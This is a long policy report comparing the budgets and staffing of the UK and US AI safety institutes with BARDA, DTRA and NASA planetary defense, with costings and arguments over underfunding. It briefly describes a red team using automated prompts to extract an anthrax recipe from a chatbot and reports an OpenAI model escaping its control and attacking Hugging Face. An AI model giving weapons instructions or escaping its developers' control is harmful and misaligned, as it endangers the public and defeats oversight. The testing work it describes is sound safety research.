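# Budgets and staffing of AI safety institutes compared with biodefense and planetary defense agencies

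## The institutes, the agencies and how governments count money and staff

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, whatever its official name. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, and several other governments have followed. The US government also runs older programs against other rare catastrophes. One pays for vaccines and drugs against biological attack and pandemics, another counters nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and a third looks for asteroids on course for Earth. The British and American AI institutes each have roughly tens of millions of dollars a year or less, while the older programs have hundreds of millions to billions. The significance of that gap depends on what each body does and whether the figures count the same thing.

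### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 to study frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Sunak launched it as the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The government wanted its own technical knowledge of what new models could do, so it would not have to rely on the companies' word. The institute began within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

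Peter Kyle, then the secretary of state at DSIT, announced the name AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that "security" better fitted the institute's concern with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias and freedom of speech would stay outside its remit. Kyle also set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, and kept possible harm from the models themselves on the agenda alongside harm from people misusing them. Budget figures for the AI Safety Institute in 2024 and the AI Security Institute in 2026 therefore refer to the same body, with a somewhat more sharply defined remit.

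In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government broke up DSIT, the department that housed AISI, and divided its work among two other departments and the Cabinet Office, according to the government's archived page for the *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. On July 22 the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office. Two days later, its *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) specified that AISI would go to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that houses No. 10 and the core Cabinet Office functions.

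Ruth Anderson, a parliamentary secretary, told the House of Lords the same in July. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, the peer Lionel Tarassenko had objected that such a reorganization takes twelve months, about three generations of frontier models, and had asked for assurances that AISI would not lose momentum. In September the Cabinet Office announced a new vice-chair for the institute in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This is consistent with the move but does not show when the budget and staff transfer. DSIT, which no longer exists, had published its 2026–27 spending plans in May, so AISI began the financial year in DSIT's accounts.

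### The American institute

The American institute has had three names in three years. Gina Raimondo, then secretary of commerce, announced it at Bletchley Park on November 1, 2023. Its job was to evaluate known and emerging risks of frontier models (Sandle and Shepardson, *US to launch its own AI safety institute*, 2023). The Department of Commerce set it up through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and technical standards (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*). *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, the notice naming Elizabeth Kelly its first director, explained that the institute would carry out duties that President Biden's executive order on AI had given the department. American documents from that period use the abbreviation AISI for the US institute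 too, which can mislead anyone searching old budgets.

On June 3, 2025, President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced a plan to remake the institute under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the change as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". NIST (2025) told its advisory committee in a briefing that month that the center would remain inside NIST.

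The center's third name came with a change in official vocabulary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but the legal definition of the technology is unchanged, Stanciuc noted in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). By the next day, NIST had retitled its general topic page on the technology *Super intelligence* (2017). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name Reuters used on October 12 in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The center's work seems to have changed less than its name. In 2025 NIST described the center as industry's main point of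 contact in government for testing "commercial AI systems", and NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has nearly the same sentence with "SI" in place of "AI".

CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, mainly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It also checks foreign systems for backdoors, helps write guidelines and voluntary standards, tracks international competition and argues abroad against regulation that the US government considers burdensome. The last two tasks have little to do with testing for danger, so this small budget also pays for work other than safety.

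CAISSI is still formally part of the Department of Commerce, but its ties to the White House have grown closer. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that center staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). If staff move while the appropriation stays at NIST, the budget and headcount will no longer describe quite the same organization.

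### The three older programs

The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests against pandemics and against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. Congress created it in the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 to fill a gap left by the Project BioShield Act of 2004. That earlier law, passed after the anthrax letters of 2001, set up a fund to buy medical countermeasures that have no commercial market. But the promise of an eventual sale did not cover the long, costly trials that came first, and small companies could not afford them. BARDA pays for that development and also manages Project BioShield.

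The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) is part of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. It opened on October 1, 1998, when the Pentagon merged several smaller organizations, including the Defense Special Weapons Agency, which studied the effects of nuclear weapons, and the On-Site Inspection Agency, which sent inspectors abroad under arms control treaties. After the Soviet Union collapsed, fears had shifted towards weapons and dangerous materials being in many more hands, and the department wanted one agency to deal with them. DTRA helps other countries secure or destroy dangerous materials, carries out treaty inspections, develops ways to detect and withstand attacks, and advises military commanders.

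Planetary defense is a line in the budget of NASA, an independent agency outside the cabinet departments, and has no agency of its own. NASA set up a program office for near-Earth objects in 1998. In 2005 Congress directed it to find 90 percent of those at least 140 meters across, and in January 2016 NASA founded the Planetary Defense Coordination Office to run the work. The budget line pays for finding and tracking near-Earth objects, and for spacecraft such as DART, which struck a small asteroid in September 2022 to test whether an impact could shift its orbit.

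These differences in form affect which costs appear in each body's accounts. DTRA is a whole agency and must pay for its own lawyers, recruiters and offices. AISI and CAISSI began as units inside much larger organizations, which probably pay some of those costs for them. DSIT's plans for 2026–27, for instance, list £368.8 million for core administration separately from the programs.

### How a sum travels through the American system

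In a hypothetical example, the president's budget request to Congress includes $20 million for a federal office that tests bridges. The request is a proposal. Congress may also pass an authorization, a law that permits the program and may cap its funding, here at $30 million. Neither the request nor the authorization provides money. Congress provides it through an appropriation, here $15 million, which is called the "enacted" figure. The appropriation gives the office budget authority, the legal power to commit up to that amount.

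The office then hires staff and signs contracts. By the end of the fiscal year, which runs from October 1 to September 30, it has committed $14 million, known as its obligations. The Treasury pays out only $9 million of that before the year closes, because contractors send their bills as they finish the work, and pays the other $5 million later. These payments are called outlays. The five figures for this office in the same year range from $9 million to $30 million. Anyone who compared its outlays with the authorization of an identical office would find a threefold gap, even though the two offices have the same budget.

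Requests call for particular caution because Congress often departs from them. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a hearing on the 2027 request, describes an example from the National Science Foundation, which funds much of US university research. The foundation proposed folding its education account into its main research account for fiscal 2026. Congress kept the two separate, and the foundation proposed the merger again for 2027.

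An agency's total budget can be a misleading guide to a small unit's funding, as the same briefing shows. NIST received $1,847.1 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration requested $853.9 million for 2027, less than half as much. About two-thirds of the drop, $663.2 million, comes from one-time projects that Congress had added for 2026 and that the administration left out of the 2027 request. The same request would more than double the budget of CAISI, as the center was then called.

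### How a sum travels through the British system

The British financial year runs from April to March, and the budget sequence starts further ahead. In a Spending Review, the Treasury limits what each department may spend over several years. Suppose the bridge office has a British counterpart, and its department sets aside £45 million for it over three years, or £15 million a year. Each year the department then asks Parliament for money in a Main Estimate. In this example it has found extra money and raises the counterpart's share to £16 million. Towards the end of the year, a Supplementary Estimate revises the plan and reduces the share to £14 million. When the accounts close, the counterpart has spent £13 million, which is called the outturn. Britain has no separate step like the American authorization with a sum attached. Outturn is the closest British equivalent of the US outlay, though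 British accounts generally record a cost when it arises rather than when the cash is paid.

Actual budget changes can be large. In the memorandum with its last Main Estimate, DSIT (2026) put day-to-day spending for 2026–27 at £917.8 million, 8.1 percent above the figure in the 2025 Spending Review. Its comparisons imply that the previous year's budget rose 9 percent during the year, from about £620 million in the Main Estimate to about £675 million in the Supplementary Estimate.

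British departments divide their spending limits into resource spending, which covers running costs such as salaries, and capital spending, which covers assets of lasting value. DSIT counted research and development as capital, so the cost of a research institute such as AISI may be split between the two. Estimates also group spending into large blocks. DSIT's breakdown of its main areas of spending has lines for the Met Office and the UK Space Agency but none for AISI, so the figure for AISI's budget has to come from other government statements.

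### One year against several

The Spending Review also leads to the most common error in comparisons of this kind, which is to treat a multi-year total as an annual budget. According to DSIT's memorandum, UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public funder of research, receives £38.6 billion over four years, of which £9.2 billion is for 2026–27. Comparing the four-year total with an American agency's annual appropriation makes UKRI's budget look about four times as large as it is. The mistake tends to overstate British budgets because ministers often announce totals for a whole review period, while US appropriations for running an agency are mostly made one year at a time.

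Dividing a multi-year total by the number of years gives a useful but inexact annual figure. A quarter of £38.6 billion is £9.65 billion, about 5 percent more than the actual figure for 2026–27, because the amount varies from year to year. The average could be much further off for a young, growing institute.

### Counting people

Headcounts vary for similar reasons. Suppose the bridge office has 40 employees, 30 of them full-time and 10 half-time. That makes 35 full-time equivalents (FTE), since two half-time workers count as one. Of the 40 employees, 24 are engineers and the rest manage, recruit or handle contracts. Another 20 engineers work in the building but are paid by a contractor. The office can truthfully give its size as 24 (engineers on staff), 35 (FTE), 40 (employees) or 60 (employees and contractors).

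The House Science Committee defines a full-time equivalent (FTE) by the regular hours that a full-time employee works over one year, so a person who joins halfway through the year adds one to the year-end headcount but only half an FTE. An organization that is hiring fast will therefore look smaller in FTE than in headcount. Staffing and budgets also don't always move together. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had about $8 million in both fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, but its FTE rose from 24 to an estimated 33.

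Contractors matter most in the comparison with the older programs. BARDA pays companies to develop its drugs and vaccines, and its employee counts don't include those companies' scientists. An AI safety institute that runs its own tests needs more experts on its payroll per dollar spent. The gap in staff can therefore be much smaller than the gap in budget, even when both are measured correctly.

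### Conventions

All sums are annual unless the text gives another period. For US bodies, this report normally uses the appropriation for the latest enacted year, in most cases fiscal 2026, and labels any requests and authorizations. For AISI, it uses the latest annual figure that the government has announced or reported, and notes whether that figure is a budget or actual spending (outturn). US fiscal 2026 and the British financial year 2026–27 overlap only from April to September 2026.

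This report converts pounds to dollars at about $1.34, the October 2026 rate, whatever year the sum comes from. Using a single rate keeps currency swings from looking like budget changes, but it does not account for differences in what a salary buys in London and Washington. The totals exclude in-kind support, such as computing time, model access or seconded staff that a body does not pay for from its own budget. Headcounts follow each body's own definition, whether that is employees, technical staff or full-time equivalents.

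## The case that AI safety institutes are underfunded

The most detailed argument that AI safety institutes are underfunded concerns the American center, which was called CAISI until September 2026. Its supporters claim that the government has given the center far more work than its budget can cover, and that governments already spend much more to prepare for other rare catastrophes.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington innovation policy think tank, takes its main example from spring 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had released Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. Within days the White House formed a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends critical infrastructure, still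 had no access to Mythos. Officials had had more than a year of warning that models were nearing this point. IFP argues that this happened because the government has too few experts to follow the technology closely and companies keep much of what they know secret from competitors.

CAISI was supposed to fill that gap. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 covers most of the center's testing and monitoring duties and adds others, such as helping to organize hackathons. The plan has no legal force, as IFP acknowledges, but it is the most complete official list of what the administration wants the center to do.

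### The Institute for Progress costing

IFP priced that list in *What Will It Cost for the US to Be Ready...* (May 13, 2026). It put CAISI's available money at about $15 million a year, with $10 million from Congress and $5 million a year from a $10 million loan spread over two years. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies update their computer systems. Agencies usually have to repay the fund over five years (Egan, Michaels and Withers, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Center for a New American Security, 2025), so CAISI's lasting funding is closer to $10 million a year.

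IFP then priced two versions of the center, starting with a "limited" CAISI at $26 million a year. It would run basic tests of whether new models can hack, can help with weapons, or contain Chinese propaganda or backdoors. It would also keep a small team at international standards bodies and meet twice a year with outside groups. It would have no staff to spare for hackathons or for joint research with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and little capacity to guide what the intelligence agencies collect on foreign AI. An "equipped" CAISI, able to do everything on the list, would cost $84 million.

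The larger estimate begins with four workstreams. The most expensive, building tests and standards, would cost $24.6 million a year. Staff would design tests of whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, study how to detect backdoors, and draft standards, such as those for secure government data centers. Running the tests and monitoring AI progress would cost $13.7 million. Part of this work is slow because evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it really solved a problem, found the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. Sharing the findings, shaping international standards and working with industry would cost $10.2 million, and bringing leading researchers into government would cost another $3.5 million.

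These sums appear to cover only staff costs. IFP takes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to get a total cost of about $350,000 per employee. The multiplier is based on NIST's accounts, in which internal operations cost 1.78 times as much as salaries. At that rate, the four workstreams would employ about 149 people.

IFP adds leaders and support staff at a rate of one for every six to ten technical employees. It then adds 10 percent for other overhead. It allows 10 percent of that larger total for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing.

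### Checking the $84 million

The workstreams add up to $52.0 million. With overhead, contracts and computing, the total rises to $67.5 million before any support staff. The table adds support staff at both ends of IFP's range, at the same $350,000 per person IFP uses for all staff. The last column shows the support staff the center would need to reach a total of $84 million.

| Annual cost, $ million (rounded) | One support employee per ten technical | One per six | Needed to reach $84 million |
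|---|---|---|---|
| Four workstreams | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Leaders and support staff | 5.2 | 8.7 | 12.7 |
| Other overhead (10%) | 5.7 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Contracts and grants (10%) | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Computing (8%) | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Total | 74.2 | 78.7 | 84.0 |

The published assumptions therefore give a total $5 million to $10 million below IFP's figure of $84 million. Reaching $84 million would take about one support employee for every four technical ones, well outside IFP's stated range. IFP does describe the total as "up to" $84 million, and its full calculation, in a public spreadsheet, may include staff that the article leaves out. The discrepancy matters little to the argument, because even $74 million is about five times what CAISI had.

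Every other item is calculated as a percentage of pay, so the total depends almost entirely on how many people the center needs and how much each one costs. Adding 10 percent more staff would raise the total by $8.4 million, while doubling the computing budget would raise it by only $5.7 million.

The cost per person is fairly well grounded, though IFP may have counted some overhead twice. It adds a further 10 percent on top of NIST's ratio of 1.78, which already covers internal running costs. Without that 10 percent, the total would be about $76 million. But IFP also applies one salary to everyone, which it says understates the pay of senior researchers.

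The staffing estimate depends more on judgment. IFP consulted people at leading AI testing organizations and compared its figures with staffing at bodies such as Britain's AISI. It notes that the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security could do some of the work on weapons tests, which would reduce the number of staff CAISI needs. But IFP also expects a finished test to last many years before it needs major changes, which looks optimistic. Egan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 36 percent on a leading test of PhD-level questions in 2023. Another OpenAI model scored 77 percent the next year, and GPT-5 reached 85 percent in 2025. Evaluators learn little about the next model from a test that current models have nearly solved, so CAISI might have to keep most of its test builders working on replacements.

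Computing could also cost far more than IFP allows. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), proposes an enlarged center with its own high-security computing facilities. It estimates that the center would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. IFP's computing budget of about $5.7 million doesn't cover such facilities.

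### Proposals in Congress and the administration

The administration agrees that CAISI needs more money, and its request comes close to IFP's limited version. For fiscal 2027 it asked for an extra $16.1 million, which would bring the center's budget to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee. The increase would support 34 new positions for AI work. NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) give the new total as $28.0 million in *NIST Budget Update*, apparently because they also count $0.9 million of general adjustments to NIST's AI funding. The administration clearly prioritized AI within a shrinking budget, since the same request would cut NIST's measurement work on quantum technology by $28 million and on biotechnology by $19 million. IFP objects that officials drew up the request before Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out.

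Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House Science Committee on July 22, 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said that people who can test advanced models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted the center to attract them for "tours of duty". Kratsios gave no figure, but Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told him at the same hearing that the center would probably need "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. OpenAI had disclosed that week that one of its models had escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools, and Obernolte cited the attack as a reason for urgency.

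Obernolte has put forward two proposals that would write the center into law, with very different amounts of funding. He and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, on June 18. The committee's text of the act would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. It would also let the center pay up to 15 technical experts more than ordinary federal rules allow.

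The House Science Committee approved the bill on June 25 by 29 votes to 0. Obernolte offered amendments to raise the authorization to $100 million and to lift the limit of 15 experts, but withdrew both. He called the bill's lower figure "insufficient", though he conceded, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman, suggested in his opening statement that funding "should perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments", but said the committee shouldn't endanger the bill's progress over it.

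The House Science Committee added to the center's duties that day but left the authorization at $20 million, an example of the supporters' first complaint. The committee's record of the meeting lists successful amendments on standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models work, and tracking AI systems that do AI research themselves. The bill had not reached a vote of the full House by the July hearing.

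Obernolte's other proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, is broader. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft in June, and it was still a draft late that month. It would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029 and give the center 27 duties, compared with eight in the original H.R. 9363. One duty is to license the private organizations that would audit AI developers and to review the auditors' findings. The money would also pay for receiving reports of serious incidents. Because the $100 million and IFP's $84 million would fund different work, their similarity is weak evidence for either figure.

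Both bills would authorize funding, but Congress would still have to appropriate it. The one exception is in the Great American AI Act, under which the center could charge large AI developers and licensed auditors fees up to the cost of its work and spend the proceeds without a further appropriation.

The fiscal 2027 appropriation would come in the annual commerce, justice and science bill. The House version passed in committee 32 to 28 on May 13 (House Appropriations Committee, 2026). It would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested (Gates and Szakal). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still preparing its draft for a committee vote on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year. That month, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News still gave the center's allocation as $10 million a year.

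IFP suggests that the administration could move money within NIST instead of waiting for Congress. According to IFP, NIST's main research account is about $1.1 billion, and about 70 percent of it is flexible. In fiscal 2026, however, Congress reserved $405.3 million of that account for particular projects, which left $843.9 million for the laboratories. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 8 percent of that money, which may be possible but would leave less for other research.

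In April, 26 organizations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee asking them to increase funding for NIST and CAISI, but did not specify an amount. The signatories include the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), IFP, Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday.

OpenAI joined the call in June. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed strengthening CAISI as the government's main institution for the safety of the most capable models. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026), the company wanted more scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington that week to ask for the money. He also asked Congress not to make developers get approval before they release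 a model. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* describes the two requests as a bargain in which the government gains the means to test models but no power to block them. OpenAI's support shows that a leading developer will accept a better-funded tester, at least one that cannot block releases, but it is weaker evidence of how much money the tester needs.

### The comparison with other catastrophes

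IFP mostly compares the cost of its $84 million center with defense spending, describing the center as available "for the cost of a single F-35A joint strike fighter" or "for a little under one hour of the Department of War's operating budget". These comparisons show that the country can afford $84 million, but almost any research program looks cheap next to the Pentagon. IFP also calculates that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match the British share of government spending.

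Biodefense, nuclear threat reduction and asteroid detection are closer parallels because the government also funds them every year to prepare for events that may never happen. IFP doesn't make these comparisons. Egan and colleagues cite nuclear history but don't compare budgets. They warn that an AI disaster could provoke a public backlash like the one after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which "derailed nuclear energy development for decades". They argue for spending early because safeguards take time to develop, and a government that waits for a threat to materialize may have none ready.

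Comparison with the older programs' budgets best supports more funding for AI safety institutes where the threats overlap. BARDA pays for drugs and vaccines against biological attack, and CAISI's work includes finding out whether AI models make such an attack easier. Under Egan and colleagues' plan for CAISI, ten biology experts would cost about $3.4 million a year. If Congress is willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on treating the victims of an attack, a few million for early warning that attacks are becoming easier seems simple to justify.

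Some legislators already put AI in the same class of risk as biological threats and asteroid impacts. The Great American AI Act draft defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. It covers models that help develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape the control of their developers or users.

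This reasoning supports spending more on AI testing but can't determine how much more. IFP starts from a list of work and estimates its cost. The budgets of BARDA, DTRA and NASA show what Congress has agreed to pay for other kinds of work, some of which is much more expensive per threat than testing software.

### Estimates by advocates of a larger center

These estimates come from people who want a larger center, so they may well be too high. IFP signed the April letter three weeks before it published its costing. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organization, supported the report by Egan and colleagues, which also calls for expanding CAISI.

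IFP's cost per employee does not appear inflated. Its $84 million would support about 185 people, or roughly $454,000 each, including contracts and computing. The administration's request for fiscal 2027 comes to about $472,000 for each of the 34 new positions, and the administration had little reason to inflate that figure because it wanted to cut NIST's total budget by more than half.

Any bias is more likely to be in the number of staff. Egan and colleagues drew up their own list of 100 staff, including ten experts each on cyber threats, biology and Chinese Communist Party influence on models. Their total is $59.2 million a year, including $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel and $5 million for computing. They put the full cost of an employee at about $342,000, close to IFP's figure, so their total is lower because they propose fewer staff. The agreement on cost per employee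 is weaker evidence than it appears, because both groups start from a salary near the top of the federal scale and add about 80 percent. But their staffing lists differ, and even the lower total is about four times the $15 million that CAISI had.

IFP's conclusion would also hold if its staffing estimate were much too high. If the center needed only half as many people as IFP estimated, it would still need $42 million a year. $15 million would be enough only if the estimate were more than five times too high.

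The list of tasks is easier to dispute, because IFP included everything that the AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary's 2025 announcement assigned to CAISI, and some of those tasks have little to do with preventing catastrophes. Removing the whole workstream on sharing findings, international standards and industry would reduce the total by about a fifth, to roughly $68 million.

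## The case against reading the gap as underfunding

The budget gap with BARDA, DTRA and NASA is evidence of underfunding only if governments should spend comparable sums on comparable dangers. A skeptic can reply that testing software costs less than making vaccines and spacecraft, or that AI companies can pay for safety themselves. They can also argue that an institute with no legal powers, uncertain access to models and no settled leadership would gain little from a bigger budget.

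### Testing software is cheaper than buying vaccines and spacecraft

The argument from cost is inferred from what the bodies do, not taken from a particular critic. Biodefense and planetary defense agencies pay for drug trials, medical stockpiles, spacecraft and the disposal of dangerous materials, which are expensive however few people the agencies employ. An AI safety institute mostly pays researchers to examine software that a developer has already paid to build.

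According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), four AISI experts in London tried to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. It refused when they asked for the ingredients in various ways. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, until it produced a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. AISI's red team, which simulates attacks on models, also got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. These serious findings took a few salaries and some computing time, which cost less than any clinical trial or rocket launch.

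The older programs also have to pay for the remedy. If astronomers find an asteroid on course for Earth, NASA needs a spacecraft to deflect it. When AISI finds a weakness in a model's safeguards, it tells the developer, which tries to fix it with its own staff. Tests are also easier to share than vaccines, because one government's use of them doesn't leave fewer for others. AISI gives away many of its testing tools, including a software package called Inspect. On this argument, comparing an institute's whole budget with BARDA's is misleading because BARDA's also pays for remedies.

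CAISI's budget also excludes some of the US government's AI testing. An executive order of June 2, 2026 directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. Republican senator Ted Budd noted in *CAISI Letter* (2026) that the same agencies would decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". Whatever they spend on this appears in their own accounts, so the center's $10 million understates what the government spends on testing AI.

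The argument is right that the ratio between two total budgets proves little, but it understates the cost of testing. Advanced models need a lot of hardware to test, as SiliconANGLE points out, and long tests need more than question-and-answer tests do. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. AISI lists £66 million a year in funding (about $88 million) and, separately, priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. Other researchers share those machines, and the £1.5 billion covers whole computing programs rather than one year's use. Still, 1 percent of it would be £15 million, nearly a quarter of AISI's annual funding.

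Secure facilities cost even more. An institute that handles unreleased models, or working instructions for weapons, needs computers that outsiders can't get into. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that a center with such facilities would cost at least $155 million to set up, which is small compared with the cost of a large drug program but more than ten times what CAISI had in 2026.

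The institutes' current work is also a poor guide to what they should spend, because their budgets partly determine what they do. Besides testing models, AISI already studies how to make them behave as intended, how to control them if they don't, and how society could cope with widespread AI. It is also distributing more than £15 million in grants for research on solutions. This work is closer to BARDA's support for drug development than to an inspection, and a government that wanted a large program of this kind could spend far more on it than a red team costs. The argument from cost also doesn't apply to IFP's $84 million figure, which isn't based on the price of vaccines.

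### AI developers can pay for safety themselves

The small public budget for AI safety may reflect a sensible division of costs between governments and AI companies. No company is responsible for asteroids or sells protection against them, and a drug for smallpox, which no longer circulates, has almost no customers except governments. If the public doesn't pay for these things, they don't get made. AI companies, by contrast, profit from their models, stand to lose customers when a model does something dangerous, and already employ many of the people who understand AI best. They can also afford to pay for safety work. Anthropic, worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, could soon be worth $900 billion, The New York Times reported in 2026. On this view, a large public budget would have taxpayers subsidize the quality control of very rich companies.

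The contrast with asteroids and smallpox is again a reconstruction, but Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supports the claim that industry should pay for testing. On July 14, 2026, he proposed a US standards body for frontier AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that polices American brokers. The firms FINRA regulates pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

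Under the plan, developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Rules could follow once the tests had been shown to work. Hassabis wanted the body running within months, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the leading AI labs would fund it and that the private sector would supply most of the infrastructure and technical talent. If that happened, much of the cost in IFP's spreadsheet would no longer fall on public budgets.

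Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were among the other executives who praised Hassabis' idea, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. In September President Trump asked developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. In October the White House launched a Super Intelligence Force to carry out an accord with six of them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up its own organization for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

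A developer's interests only partly overlap with the public's. The victims of a biological attack may not be customers of the company whose model helped the attacker. A company that delays a model to make it safer bears the full cost, while everyone shares the benefit and a rival may take the sales. Developers sometimes hold models back anyway. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in the world's networks. But relying on such restraint means trusting each company to make the same choice every time.

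AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including models from Anthropic and Google, which have their own safety teams. This shows that outsiders find problems that the companies miss or leave unfixed. It doesn't prove that the companies spent too little, since there may be gaps that nobody yet knows how to close on any budget. Rishi Sunak, AISI's founder, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The heads of the main developers largely agree. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all want outside scrutiny of frontier models before release, and calls this a break with the industry's habit of reporting on itself.

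Governments also test products in other rich industries, so an industry's ability to pay has not settled who should do the testing. Carmakers have plenty of money and a commercial interest in safe cars, but the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration still crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets standards, as ABC News observed in its report on CAISSI.

It also does not settle how large a public tester should be. Developers could pay fees to a government body, as the draft Great American AI Act would allow. If they paid for a private body on Hassabis's model instead, the government would still need people able to judge its tests. Bloomberg reported that this job would go to the SEC, whose expertise is in securities markets. Without AI experts of its own or on loan, the SEC would have to take the industry's word for the results, which Britain set up AISI to avoid.

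Industry funding is also poorly suited to testing models from companies outside the scheme. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open-weight release, which would let anyone download and run it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. American developers could be made to pay for such tests, but the argument that each company should bear the cost of its own risks would not justify charging them to check a competitor's product.

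So the argument supports charging the industry for testing. It gives much less support to leaving the public body small.

### An institute without authority may gain little from money

*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, clearly states the objection that money is not the main constraint. It argues that raising CAISI's funding, even to the British level, might not give it the authority to do its job, because neither AI companies nor other parts of the government have any legal duty to listen to it. The article presents money as one of several things CAISI lacks.

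In May 2026 the center signed new voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Developers can legally decline to sign, and those that do sign don't have to follow the center's advice.

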